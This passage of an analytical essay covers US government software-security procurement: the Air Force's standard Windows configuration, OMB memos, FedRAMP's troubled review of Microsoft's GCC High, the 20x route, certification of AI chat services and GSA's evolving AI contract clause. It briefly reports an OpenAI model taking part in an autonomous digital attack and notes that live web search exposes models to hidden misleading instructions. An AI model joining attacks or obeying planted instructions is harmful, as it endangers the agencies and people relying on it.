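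As a hypothetical example, if a technician needed a day to test a patch on one configuration, testing it on 2,000 configurations would take 2,000 days of work, and testing it on three would take three. The delay would shrink by less than the work, because technicians at different bases could test at the same time.

Gilligan told Zetter that ordinary patches used to take well over 100 days and emergency patches 57, and that the average for critical patches fell to 72 hours. Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007) also gives 57 days and under 72 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts* reported that Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, who became chief information officer in November 2005, put the new time at a day and a half. All these numbers come from the Air Force or its admirers, without a definition of when a patch counted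 as installed. Seventy-two hours was also a target, which Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Peterson as expecting to reach within a year.

Even if the true figure was a week, the improvement was enough to protect an organisation from Code Red. The worm struck at most seven weeks after Microsoft had published the patch, before an organisation that needed 57 days for an emergency would have installed it.

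Some of the credit belongs to better software for distributing patches, as Roger Grimes, a Microsoft security architect, pointed out in a reply that Schneier printed in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*. The Air Force got automated patching tools along with the standard settings, so we can't tell from its figures how much each helped. Gilligan also said that the new configuration blocked 85% of attacks and cut help-desk calls by 40%, but he didn't explain how anyone had measured the attacks.

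The Air Force had to do much of the work itself. It spent two years listing its applications and testing them against the new settings, and rewrote some of its own programs. Heitkamp's slides show that more than three-quarters of the incompatibilities arose because a program expected its user to have administrator rights or wrote to restricted parts of Windows. The Air Force aimed to convert every computer by the end of 2006, but by April 2007 it had converted over 425,000 of 510,198. The slides give this as 92%, which is right only if one leaves out the about 50,000 computers with approved exceptions. Gilligan said the change needed a lot of attention from senior officers because the technical staff disliked losing control.

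### From one buyer to the whole government

The Energy Department tried the same idea on a smaller scale before the Air Force did. In September 2003 its chief information officer, Karen Evans, announced a contract for Oracle to deliver its database software with about 250 recommended settings already in place. Route Fifty's *Energy and Oracle negotiate a license with security benchmarks* (2003) reports that Oracle also agreed to test security patches against those settings. The first phase was worth only $5 million, and Evans told IT World Canada that the settings cost nothing extra.

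In *Feds Muscling Greater Security Out of Tech Firms* (Fisher, 2003), Oracle executive Tim Hoechst said the department had been "very aggressive in getting us to do things we might not have done otherwise". His remark is better evidence of buyer pressure than anything Microsoft's staff said about 2002. The size of the contract can't explain Oracle's cooperation. The more likely reasons are that other agencies might copy the terms and that, as a security executive told Fisher, software companies hoped to avoid regulation. The government was not consistent, though. In July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security, which had helped write the Oracle benchmark, signed a $90 million contract with Microsoft that had no explicit security terms.

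Evans soon moved to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues memos directing federal agencies. She cited the Air Force as a model when OMB extended the approach to the whole government in March 2007. The formal order, *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems* (Johnson, 2007), gave agencies until 1 February 2008 to adopt standard settings for Windows XP and Vista. These settings became the Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC).

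A second memo, *Ensuring New Acquisitions Include Common Security Configurations* (Evans and Denett, 2007), extended the pressure to other software companies by giving agencies wording for their contracts. The wording addressed the problems that had held up the Air Force. A vendor had to certify that its program worked properly on an FDCC computer, that installing or patching it would not change the settings, and that ordinary users could run it without administrator rights.

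Agencies complied unevenly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 of them in *Information Security* (2010). None had applied all 674 settings to all the computers concerned. Eleven had finished installing a reduced set they chose themselves. Only eight had put the required wording into their contracts, and the Defense Department was among the 13 that had not. OMB was partly to blame, because it asked for implementation plans about three months before agencies could see the settings. GAO also found that nobody had developed measures of whether the programme reduced risk or cost, although officials at two agencies credited it with stopping recent infections.

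Gartner's John Pescatore supported the mandate, but Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Burton Group, called it "a little thing". Lindstrom said in *The feds weigh in on Windows security* (Evers, 2007) that the world's largest companies had used standard configurations for 10 to 15 years. He was probably right that the idea was old, but the Air Force added to it by getting the vendor to test against its configuration.

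### What did other customers get?

Soon after the deal, SC Media quoted Chris Hoff, the security chief of a California credit union. He liked the idea of large buyers demanding safer operating systems, but only if the results could help more people. He saw no value in changes that were proprietary, classified, or unsuitable for ordinary users.

CIS gave away the Oracle settings, and Grimes wrote that anyone could download the FDCC settings, and even complete copies of Windows with those settings applied. He was correcting Zetter's article, which had said that you had to join the Air Force to get the secure version. The Air Force used the same Windows as every other customer, and Microsoft had helped choose the settings, as it would for any company that hired it.

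This answers Hoff's worry about secrecy but makes the contract look less impressive, because a customer who bought Windows in a shop still had to find the settings and apply them. Companies with a security department could do that, and Lindstrom's large companies already had something similar. Households and small firms mostly could not, so they needed Microsoft to change the default settings. Hoechst explained why a vendor might hesitate to change them. Some of Oracle's customers wanted to protect data above all else, while some research scientists wanted every security setting removed so that they could write data faster.

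According to *Can the feds buy their way to better cyber security?*, Paller argued that the deal had also changed the defaults, leading Microsoft to build similar security into the products it sold to many other buyers. The evidence for this is thin. When Zetter asked Microsoft whether any of the locked-down configuration had reached consumer versions, the company did not respond. Heitkamp's slides suggest that much of the influence went from Microsoft to the Air Force. For Vista, the Air Force started from 352 settings in a published high-security template and changed only 41 of them. Microsoft had also tightened the defaults in Windows Server 2003 before the Air Force signed the deal.

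The evidence of an effect on Microsoft's advice is better. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft DOD Defining Windows 7 Security* (2009) describes Microsoft and the Defense Department trying to align the public security guide for Windows 7 with the FDCC. Other customers may also have gained from the rule about administrator rights, because a company that rewrote its program for the government would presumably sell the same program to everyone. That gain was probably modest, since only eight agencies used the wording.

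### Asking vendors how they write their code

A secure configuration can disable features an attacker might use, but it cannot fix flaws in the remaining code. Eugene Spafford, a computer security professor at Purdue University, warned in Government Executive's *OMB sets security standards for Windows computers* (2007) that standardising on buggy software could make things worse, presumably because every computer would then have the same flaw.

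After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates, the government began to address the security of the code itself. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young 2022), OMB memo M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following secure development practices set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rule covered new software and major new versions. Agencies had 270 days to collect the producers' statements for critical software and a year for everything else.

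A vendor that could not attest to a practice had to say so, describe what it did instead and produce a plan to fix the gap. The agency could still use the software if it found this satisfactory. Agencies could require an outside assessment for critical products, but the minimum requirement was the vendor's own attestation.

The Air Force could check its settings with a scan, but an agency with a signed form could not check whether the vendor's programmers had reviewed their code. The form therefore did little to reduce the information asymmetry that Akerlof and Anderson described. Vendors had some reason to answer truthfully, because lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a vendor could follow every practice on the list and still ship a serious flaw.

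On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement by rescinding M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16, in memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. "Unproven" is fair, but the memo also contains no evidence that the forms had diverted any investment.

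Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write security policies to match their own risks. They no longer have to require the attestation form from vendors, but they may, and they may also require a vendor to supply a list of its software's components on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB rescinds the common form secure software attestation requirement* (2026) describes the memo as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. Only a third of the agencies GAO reviewed had fully adopted the 2007 contract wording when it was compulsory, so I don't expect many to insist on an optional form.

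## What does FedRAMP authorization tell a buyer about a product?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for US agencies. Unlike OMB's attestation form, it requires someone other than the vendor to examine the evidence. A FedRAMP authorization usually means a firm paid by the vendor has tested the service against a list of security requirements, and a small government office has accepted the results as a basis for agencies' decisions. Authorization doesn't mean the office considers the service secure. In December 2024, FedRAMP authorized a Microsoft product whose security its own reviewers had said they could not judge. For an AI service, the review covers the computers, accounts and data around the model, but not how the model behaves.

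### The traditional route

The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011, when it was telling agencies to move to the cloud. Until then each agency had vetted every service for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP was supposed to replace this with one thorough review that all agencies could reuse.

A vendor first needs to know its impact level, which depends on how much harm a leak or failure could do. Low covers limited harm, Moderate covers serious harm, and High covers "severe or catastrophic" harm. Each level has a set of security controls from NIST's catalogue, with more controls at higher levels. A control might require the vendor to close the accounts of people who leave, review its logs, or check that it can restore its backups. The vendor writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control.

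The vendor then hires a FedRAMP-approved third-party assessor to test the service and write a report. An agency that wants the product sponsors it, reads the plan and the report, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it does, it issues an authorization to operate and can start using the product straight away. Finally, FedRAMP reviews the package. If satisfied, it adds its own authorization, and other agencies can rely on the same package when they decide whether to use the product.

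FedRAMP now calls its own decision a "certification" to distinguish it from the agency's decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It has also renamed the Low, Moderate and High levels Classes B, C and D, and added Class A as an entry level for vendors that plan to seek a higher class.

The vendor chooses and pays its assessor, as under the Common Criteria. FedRAMP can withdraw an assessor's accreditation, which gives the assessor some reason to be strict. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told the non-profit news organisation ProPublica that the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. But FedRAMP evidently saw a risk, because it encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they didn't want to raise with their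 clients.

### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 email, chat and document services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some interviewees were anonymous, but Microsoft agrees that there was a dispute lasting years, though it disagrees about the cause.

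The Justice Department sponsored the product, approved it in early 2020 and soon used it throughout the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April. Its reviewers noticed that the package had no data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and show where it is encrypted. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that anyone who intercepts the data can't read it. If data crosses ten servers and travels unencrypted between two of them, an attacker can intercept and read it there.

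Microsoft said that diagrams for every service would be too difficult. The reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service, and moving on to the others once they had enough detail. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, which left out where along the route the data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template showing what it wanted, but Microsoft's diagrams never had enough detail, and one reviewer recalled that they never got past Exchange.

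John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". He conceded that the company's drawings might have been incompetent, but said no standard existed for drawing them. The template and the reviewers' statement that Amazon and Google routinely provided the same detail make this excuse less convincing. ProPublica's sources thought the real difficulty was old code. Microsoft had built its cloud services partly from decades-old software, and its own engineers had struggled to map them. Microsoft replied that it runs a much broader platform than companies that started later, and that it is continually working to separate and secure the platform's parts.

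The assessors Microsoft hired, first Coalfire and then Kratos, had similar trouble. A former reviewer said both firms privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said that Microsoft had submitted every required diagram. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

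If the former reviewer is right, the private warnings helped FedRAMP but not the agencies, which saw only the official recommendation. GSA says assessors should report such problems as formal findings so that the vendor can fix them. That would be better for everyone else, but the assessor might lose the client.

### Approval after the fact

Agencies kept adopting GCC High during the long review. FedRAMP's public Marketplace listed it as "in process", which helped advertise the product, and other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met the standards. Defence contractors also adopted it, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as compliant.

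In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had already authorized. They stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. The White House's chief information security officer then called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, who understood that he had support for holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. That October, Conrad ended the GCC High review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorization. Over three and a half years, his staff had spent 480 hours on the review, including 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, which is equal to 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. The review took so long mainly because FedRAMP was waiting for answers for much of that time.

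Microsoft appealed to its customer, the Justice Department. A department official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December 2023, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. If FedRAMP didn't trust an assessor it had approved, he said, it should take that up with the assessor. He had a point about FedRAMP's responsibility for its assessors, but his approach would have left the last independent technical check to a firm paid by Microsoft.

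Rogers had reasons to support Microsoft. She had approved the product herself, and removing it would have been expensive and difficult for her department. The department also considered the cloud safer than its old data centres. It found complaining about the examiner easier than pressing the vendor. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions on GCC High. She stands by her department's evaluation.

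Meanwhile the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts under the Department of Homeland Security, investigated the Chinese break-in. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It concluded that the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 instruction to choose security over new features. In May Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff much the same instruction, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

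FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the GCC High review that summer with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine other evidence, but its leader soon complained about "getting stiff-armed" by Microsoft. The team got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said such language would normally go with a rejection. Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it this feedback.

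This second review is the best evidence that the problem was not limited to the drawings, because a new team used a different method and still could not see enough of the system to judge it.

FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. The team wrote in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it, and that an authorization with continued oversight was "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and advised agencies to study the package and question Microsoft directly. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions.

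By the time FedRAMP was ready to refuse GCC High, the buyers had already signed, and much of the harm from a refusal would have fallen on them. FedRAMP might have done better to refuse in late 2020, when fewer agencies depended on the product. An agency that read only the Marketplace listing would have learned that GCC High had passed. It would have had to read the cover report to learn that FedRAMP didn't know how secure the product was.

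ProPublica's investigation shows that the review failed, but it doesn't report that anyone broke into GCC High. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to maintain its systems, including GCC High, although the department barred foreigners from such work. Who can get into a system is among the most basic things a security review should establish, but the written security plan didn't mention these engineers. Microsoft says it had told department officials about them before 2020, and it has ended the practice in government systems.

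Officials also disagree about what FedRAMP is for. A 2024 White House memo said it "must be an expert program that can analyze and validate" vendors' security claims. GSA now says its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. GSA's account fits the GCC High decision fairly well, but many agencies lack the staff to make much use of the information.

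Prosecution is a possible backstop against dishonest vendors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its faults from the assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. The threat of prosecution discourages lying but does little about vendors that just send incomplete answers.

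### FedRAMP 20x

By the autumn of 2024 FedRAMP was, in its own words, "operating in crisis". FedRAMP (2025) admits that final authorization was taking over a year, sometimes nearly two, and that just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years (about 27 a year). In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route called FedRAMP 20x.

The main change is in the evidence a vendor must provide. A traditional security plan might say that the vendor removes administrator rights from people who no longer need them. Under 20x, the vendor has to show that those rights have been removed, preferably with an automated check on its live systems. For example, it might run a program every night that lists all the administrator accounts and flags any that nobody has approved.

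FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists more than 40 of the outcomes that vendors have to show. Each user or device should be able to reach only the resources it needs. The vendor should review its logs, keep an inventory it can generate automatically, and test whether it can recover from an incident. Many of the indicators require the vendor to review something "persistently", whereas older assessments often covered only a single point in time.

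FedRAMP still has assessors check whether the vendor did what it documented and whether that produces the intended result. They must examine the working service, not only its documents. Under the route without a sponsor, they no longer have to produce a separate assessment report. The vendor puts the assessor's summaries into its own package, and the assessor has to confirm that the vendor hasn't changed their meaning. This is a sensible precaution, but the assessor still depends on the vendor for work.

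20x also removes the need for an agency sponsor, which opens the market to vendors that could not get an agency to adopt them before they had approval. OpenAI once asked USAID, the foreign aid agency that the administration later dismantled, to help it through the process, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. Dropping the sponsor may also make FedRAMP more independent, since GCC High's sponsor sided with Microsoft.

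FedRAMP first tested the 20x route on a small scale. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that vendors submitted 26 complete packages for the Low pilot between May and August 2025, and that FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of them during that phase. Another FedRAMP summary reports 14 qualifying submissions for the Moderate pilot, with the first authorizations in March 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that Classes B and C would open to all vendors on 31 August, and that FedRAMP would stop taking new applications by the traditional route on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP plans to end existing traditional authorizations by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. Class D, the highest level, is still at the pilot stage under 20x.

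### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers urged FedRAMP to put conversational AI services at the front of the queue. FedRAMP (2025) published five criteria. A service had to:

- offer features that large organisations need, such as a single login and different permissions for different roles
- guarantee that it would keep customers' data separate and protected
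- show demand from at least five of the large agencies, or get the council's recommendation
- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

Only the first two criteria describe the product itself. The data guarantee includes an AI-specific provision that bars the vendor from letting anything the model has learned leave an agency's environment without permission, because a model that learns from the agency's documents may later reproduce parts of them. None of the criteria covers what the model is capable of or how its developer has tested it.

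FedRAMP announced in December 2025 that it would itself assess the first three AI services (FedRAMP (2025)). This removed the problem of vendors paying their own assessors, much as the Orange Book had done. But the same announcement said the authorizations would be "legitimizing the use" of services that the companies were offering to agencies at heavy discounts, and Waterman wrote that OMB expected rapid adoption across government. This suggests that FedRAMP's managers wanted the services to pass, which is also a conflict of interest.

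OpenAI was the first company to get priority, on 2 September 2025. FedRAMP's official listing shows its product as certified from 9 January 2026, about 18 weeks later, including six weeks of government shutdown. In GSA's announcement of the AI programme, its deputy administrator had spoken of cutting authorization from months to a few weeks. Excluding the shutdown, OpenAI's certification took about twelve weeks, which is longer than that but far shorter than two years. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

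The position in early November 2026 comes from Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*:

| Product | Class under 20x | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | C (formerly Moderate) | Full certification |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | C (formerly Moderate) | Pilot certification |
| Google's Gemini for Government | B (formerly Low) | Pilot certification |
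| Anthropic products | None yet | In process |

"Pilot" means that the vendor qualified before FedRAMP issued its final rules in June. The Marketplace has marked the difference publicly since October.

Agencies can also use some models through a cloud provider that has its own authorization. Precision Federal's *FedRAMP 20x*, a guide from a federal contractor, lists Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's government cloud and Gemini on Google's Vertex AI, both at High. If the guide is right, Gemini is authorized at Low in one product and at High in another. The level therefore applies to the service that runs the model, and a buyer shouldn't use it to compare models.

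How much agencies rely on these certificates is unclear. The official listings show only one agency authorization for ChatGPT and two for Gemini (FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*), but FedRAMP says that agencies already use pilot products widely and that it lacks the data to show this. Still, FedRAMP's *Continuing Our Commitment to Public Engagement* (2026) calls adoption and reuse by agencies a "recurring challenge".

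### More reviews with fewer people

FedRAMP has sped up while its budget and staff have shrunk. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, with $10 million allocated for 2026. The program had lost about 50 people that year, leaving 28, and wanted a staff of 43. In 2026, ProPublica found that it had a $10 million budget and roughly two dozen employees.

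In January 2026, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman announced a plan to recruit security engineers, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026*. In July he complained on LinkedIn that federal hiring was "terribly broken" and that its preference for veterans could be unfair. GSA put him on leave for the remarks about veterans and let him return in late August (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*).

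Nearly 100 products were going through 20x in November. If each needed the 480 hours that FedRAMP spent on GCC High before October 2023, they would take about 48,000 hours in total. A staff of two dozen, each working 1,800 hours a year, has about 43,000 hours, and some of that time must go to services FedRAMP has already certified. Most products are simpler than GCC High, but the office still can't examine many of them closely, so it has to rely on the automated evidence and the assessors.

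Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP has become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme has stronger oversight than it did in 2020. The published numbers don't show which account is right. GSA counted 124 new authorizations by August of fiscal 2025, more than a third of the total from FedRAMP's first 13 years. Better methods could explain that increase, but so could less careful reviews. A count of the serious flaws that agencies or attackers found after certification, for each of the two routes, would help, but FedRAMP doesn't seem to publish one.

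Supporters of 20x have a good argument that it produces better evidence. A written plan can be out of date by the time it is read, and a reviewer who spends months on its wording may learn less than one who sees last night's test results. OpenAI wrote that it had not had to choose "between speed and rigor". Any newly authorised vendor would have reason to say this, but the claim is plausible for a young company whose systems run on modern cloud infrastructure.

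GCC High would have been a harder test for automated checks. They would probably have exposed the slow repairs and poor scanning much earlier, because those are easy to measure. They would have helped less with the encryption gaps the reviewers feared, since a vendor can only automate checks on the parts of a system it has mapped. GSA describes 20x as suited to companies that already use modern infrastructure and follow good practice. Old, complex products most need a thorough human review, and FedRAMP has fewer people to do that than it had in 2020.

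Some of the new rules would have helped with GCC High. Since July 2026, the Marketplace can show that a certified product is "In Remediation" or under a corrective action plan, and each product has a public log of changes kept by FedRAMP. These statuses give FedRAMP an option between approval and refusal, and buyers can see them without opening the package. Since November, the Marketplace has also shown which outside services a product depends on and whether FedRAMP has certified them.

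It is less certain whether FedRAMP can refuse a product in time. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs said that vendors need no existing certification to win its cloud contracts (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This is fair to new companies, which might otherwise never get a first customer. But if an agency starts using a product before the review is over, it could end up like the Justice Department, with a service that FedRAMP no longer feels able to reject.

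### What the review covers in an AI service

The key security indicators apply to AI companies as they do to any other cloud vendor. Several cover hosting, including whether the vendor limits network traffic, protects itself against floods of requests and keeps usable backups. Others cover access, including how staff log in and whether the vendor disables a privileged account after suspicious activity. The indicators also cover the vendor's suppliers and how it develops software. An agency worried about a chatbot vendor leaking its files has good reason to want these safeguards.

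The version of ChatGPT that agencies get has some further protections. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that requests must go to a separate government address, that access is more restricted than in the ordinary business product, and that the company doesn't train its models on customers' data. Web search uses stored copies of pages, whereas Perplexity's certified product searches the live web. Live search gives fresher answers but exposes the model to anything just put on a page, including instructions meant to mislead it. Both products have the same class, which the Marketplace describes as reflecting "documentation and ongoing reporting requirements", so a buyer who cares about this difference has to read further than the certificate.

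The indicators on hosting, access, logging, recovery and suppliers don't test the model's behaviour. An assessor following them would not measure how often the model invents facts, whether it helps a user plan a crime, or whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document. The access and logging indicators could still limit the damage if a model misbehaved inside the vendor's systems, because strict permissions would restrict what it could reach and logs would help staff find out what it had done. But the agency decides which of its own files and tools the model can use, and the vendor's certificate doesn't cover that decision.

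A FedRAMP authorization also stays in place when the vendor adds new models to the service. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorized. Weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack, as Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. FedRAMP's new rules generally have vendors notify it of significant changes instead of asking for permission (FedRAMP). A full review of every new model would leave agencies months behind, and they would learn little about the models from it unless FedRAMP started testing them. An agency that wants assurances about the model itself has to ask the developer for them, and write them into the contract to be able to enforce them.

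## What do governments write into their AI contracts?

An agency that wants enforceable promises about an AI model has to get them into the contract. Since 2024, the US government has used three OMB memos and a GSA contract clause to set out what to ask for. GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. The clause strongly protects government data and lets agencies test a model themselves. Its rules on the model's behaviour mostly concern accuracy and political bias, and GSA softened the strictest of them after vendors and civil-liberties groups objected. Very little in the memos or the clause covers how a developer's other customers use the same model.

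### The White House memos

OMB issued the first memo, M-24-18, in September 2024 under President Biden, telling agencies to protect their data, avoid lock-in, and manage the risks of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The memo applied to solicitations (formal requests for offers from vendors) issued from 23 March 2025. OMB replaced it with M-25-22 eleven days later, on 3 April.

M-25-22 kept much of its predecessor, including the requirements that agencies guard against lock-in and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It added an instruction to favour American AI. A companion memo, M-25-21, replaced the rights and safety categories with "high-impact" AI, roughly, systems whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies have to test such a system and assess its impact before using it, and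 they need the vendor's cooperation for both.

The third memo, M-26-04, is much narrower. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order when they buy large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. There are two principles:

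- Truth-seeking: the model should answer factual questions truthfully and objectively, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model should be nonpartisan and should not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

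Agencies check for these qualities mainly by requesting documents. Every solicitation for an LLM must request at least the acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the product; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox. A system card usually summarises the model's training, known risks, safeguards and test scores.

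An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can request a second set of documents. These can cover:

- how training affected the model's factual accuracy
- the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- the vendor's own bias tests and how it ran them
- any training that took place outside the United States
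- any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules
- filters, instructions or extra training added by a vendor that did not develop the model.

The card is probably the most useful of these documents for safety. Agencies request it to check for bias, but it also describes other risks. Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures when comparing offers if the solicitation provides for it, so an agency could favour the vendor with the better safety testing, though it doesn't have to. The minimum list requires little extra work from the leading developers, because they already publish most of it.

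The contract terms became compulsory for new solicitations on 11 December 2025, the day of the memo. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report biased outputs. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also doesn't require agencies to apply them to models they get under a free, open-source licence. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

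### The first draft and the power to refuse

GSA turns this policy into contract language. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors and agreed prices that agencies across the government use, so a clause added there reaches a large part of the market. On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft of clause 552.239-7001. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which had resisted a Pentagon demand for "any lawful use" of its models.

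GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting terms of the contractor or the company that supplied the model. The clause, proposed three months after OMB told agencies to collect vendors' acceptable use policies, would have let agencies ignore much of them.

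Under the draft's one exception, the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer can train a model to decline a request, which puts the refusal in the weights, or block the request with a separate filter in front of the model. The draft would apparently have let trained refusals stay while requiring vendors to remove filters that enforced their own policies. GSA did not define "discretionary", so a vendor could not tell which filters it would have had to remove.

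The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, pointed out in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that all modern foundation models have safeguards against, for example, giving instructions for building weapons or encouraging self-harm. If the rule treated these safeguards as discretionary, vendors would have to remove them or stop selling to the government. The coalition asked GSA to state that the rule did not cover refusals for legal, security or essential safety reasons.

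The coalition's members had many other complaints about the draft. It banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed, which the coalition thought would rule out products containing open-source models. It made the contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly provided the AI. It also gave the government ownership of anything the contractor developed specifically for the government. The coalition warned that a company that made its AI safer while working for an agency might be unable to use the improvement for its other customers. In the Air Force's case, the concern had been that the benefits of a government contract would not reach other buyers, and this draft could have legally prevented them from doing so.

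GSA (2026) had told vendors that it would consider their comments but not respond to them formally. Its response was the next draft.

### How the clause changed

GSA published that draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, compared the two versions in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. They report that GSA removed both the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes of the contract and the product's commercially available features. The coalition had asked only for a safety exemption, not the removal of the whole rule. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

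The bias rule, by contrast, became stricter. In March contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI followed the two principles, but in June they had to ensure it without that qualification. A reseller could no longer defend itself by citing the model maker's practices.

GSA received more than 75 comments on its draft AI clause over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes two objections from opposite ends of the supply chain. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected on behalf of the publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a publisher may never see government data or know that an agency is using its model, so it couldn't carry out the duties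 the draft would have passed down to it. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make rules for the whole government. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts.

GSA settled on a final text at the end of September and issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for almost exactly that, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Will's account does not mention the ban on refusals returning.

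| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
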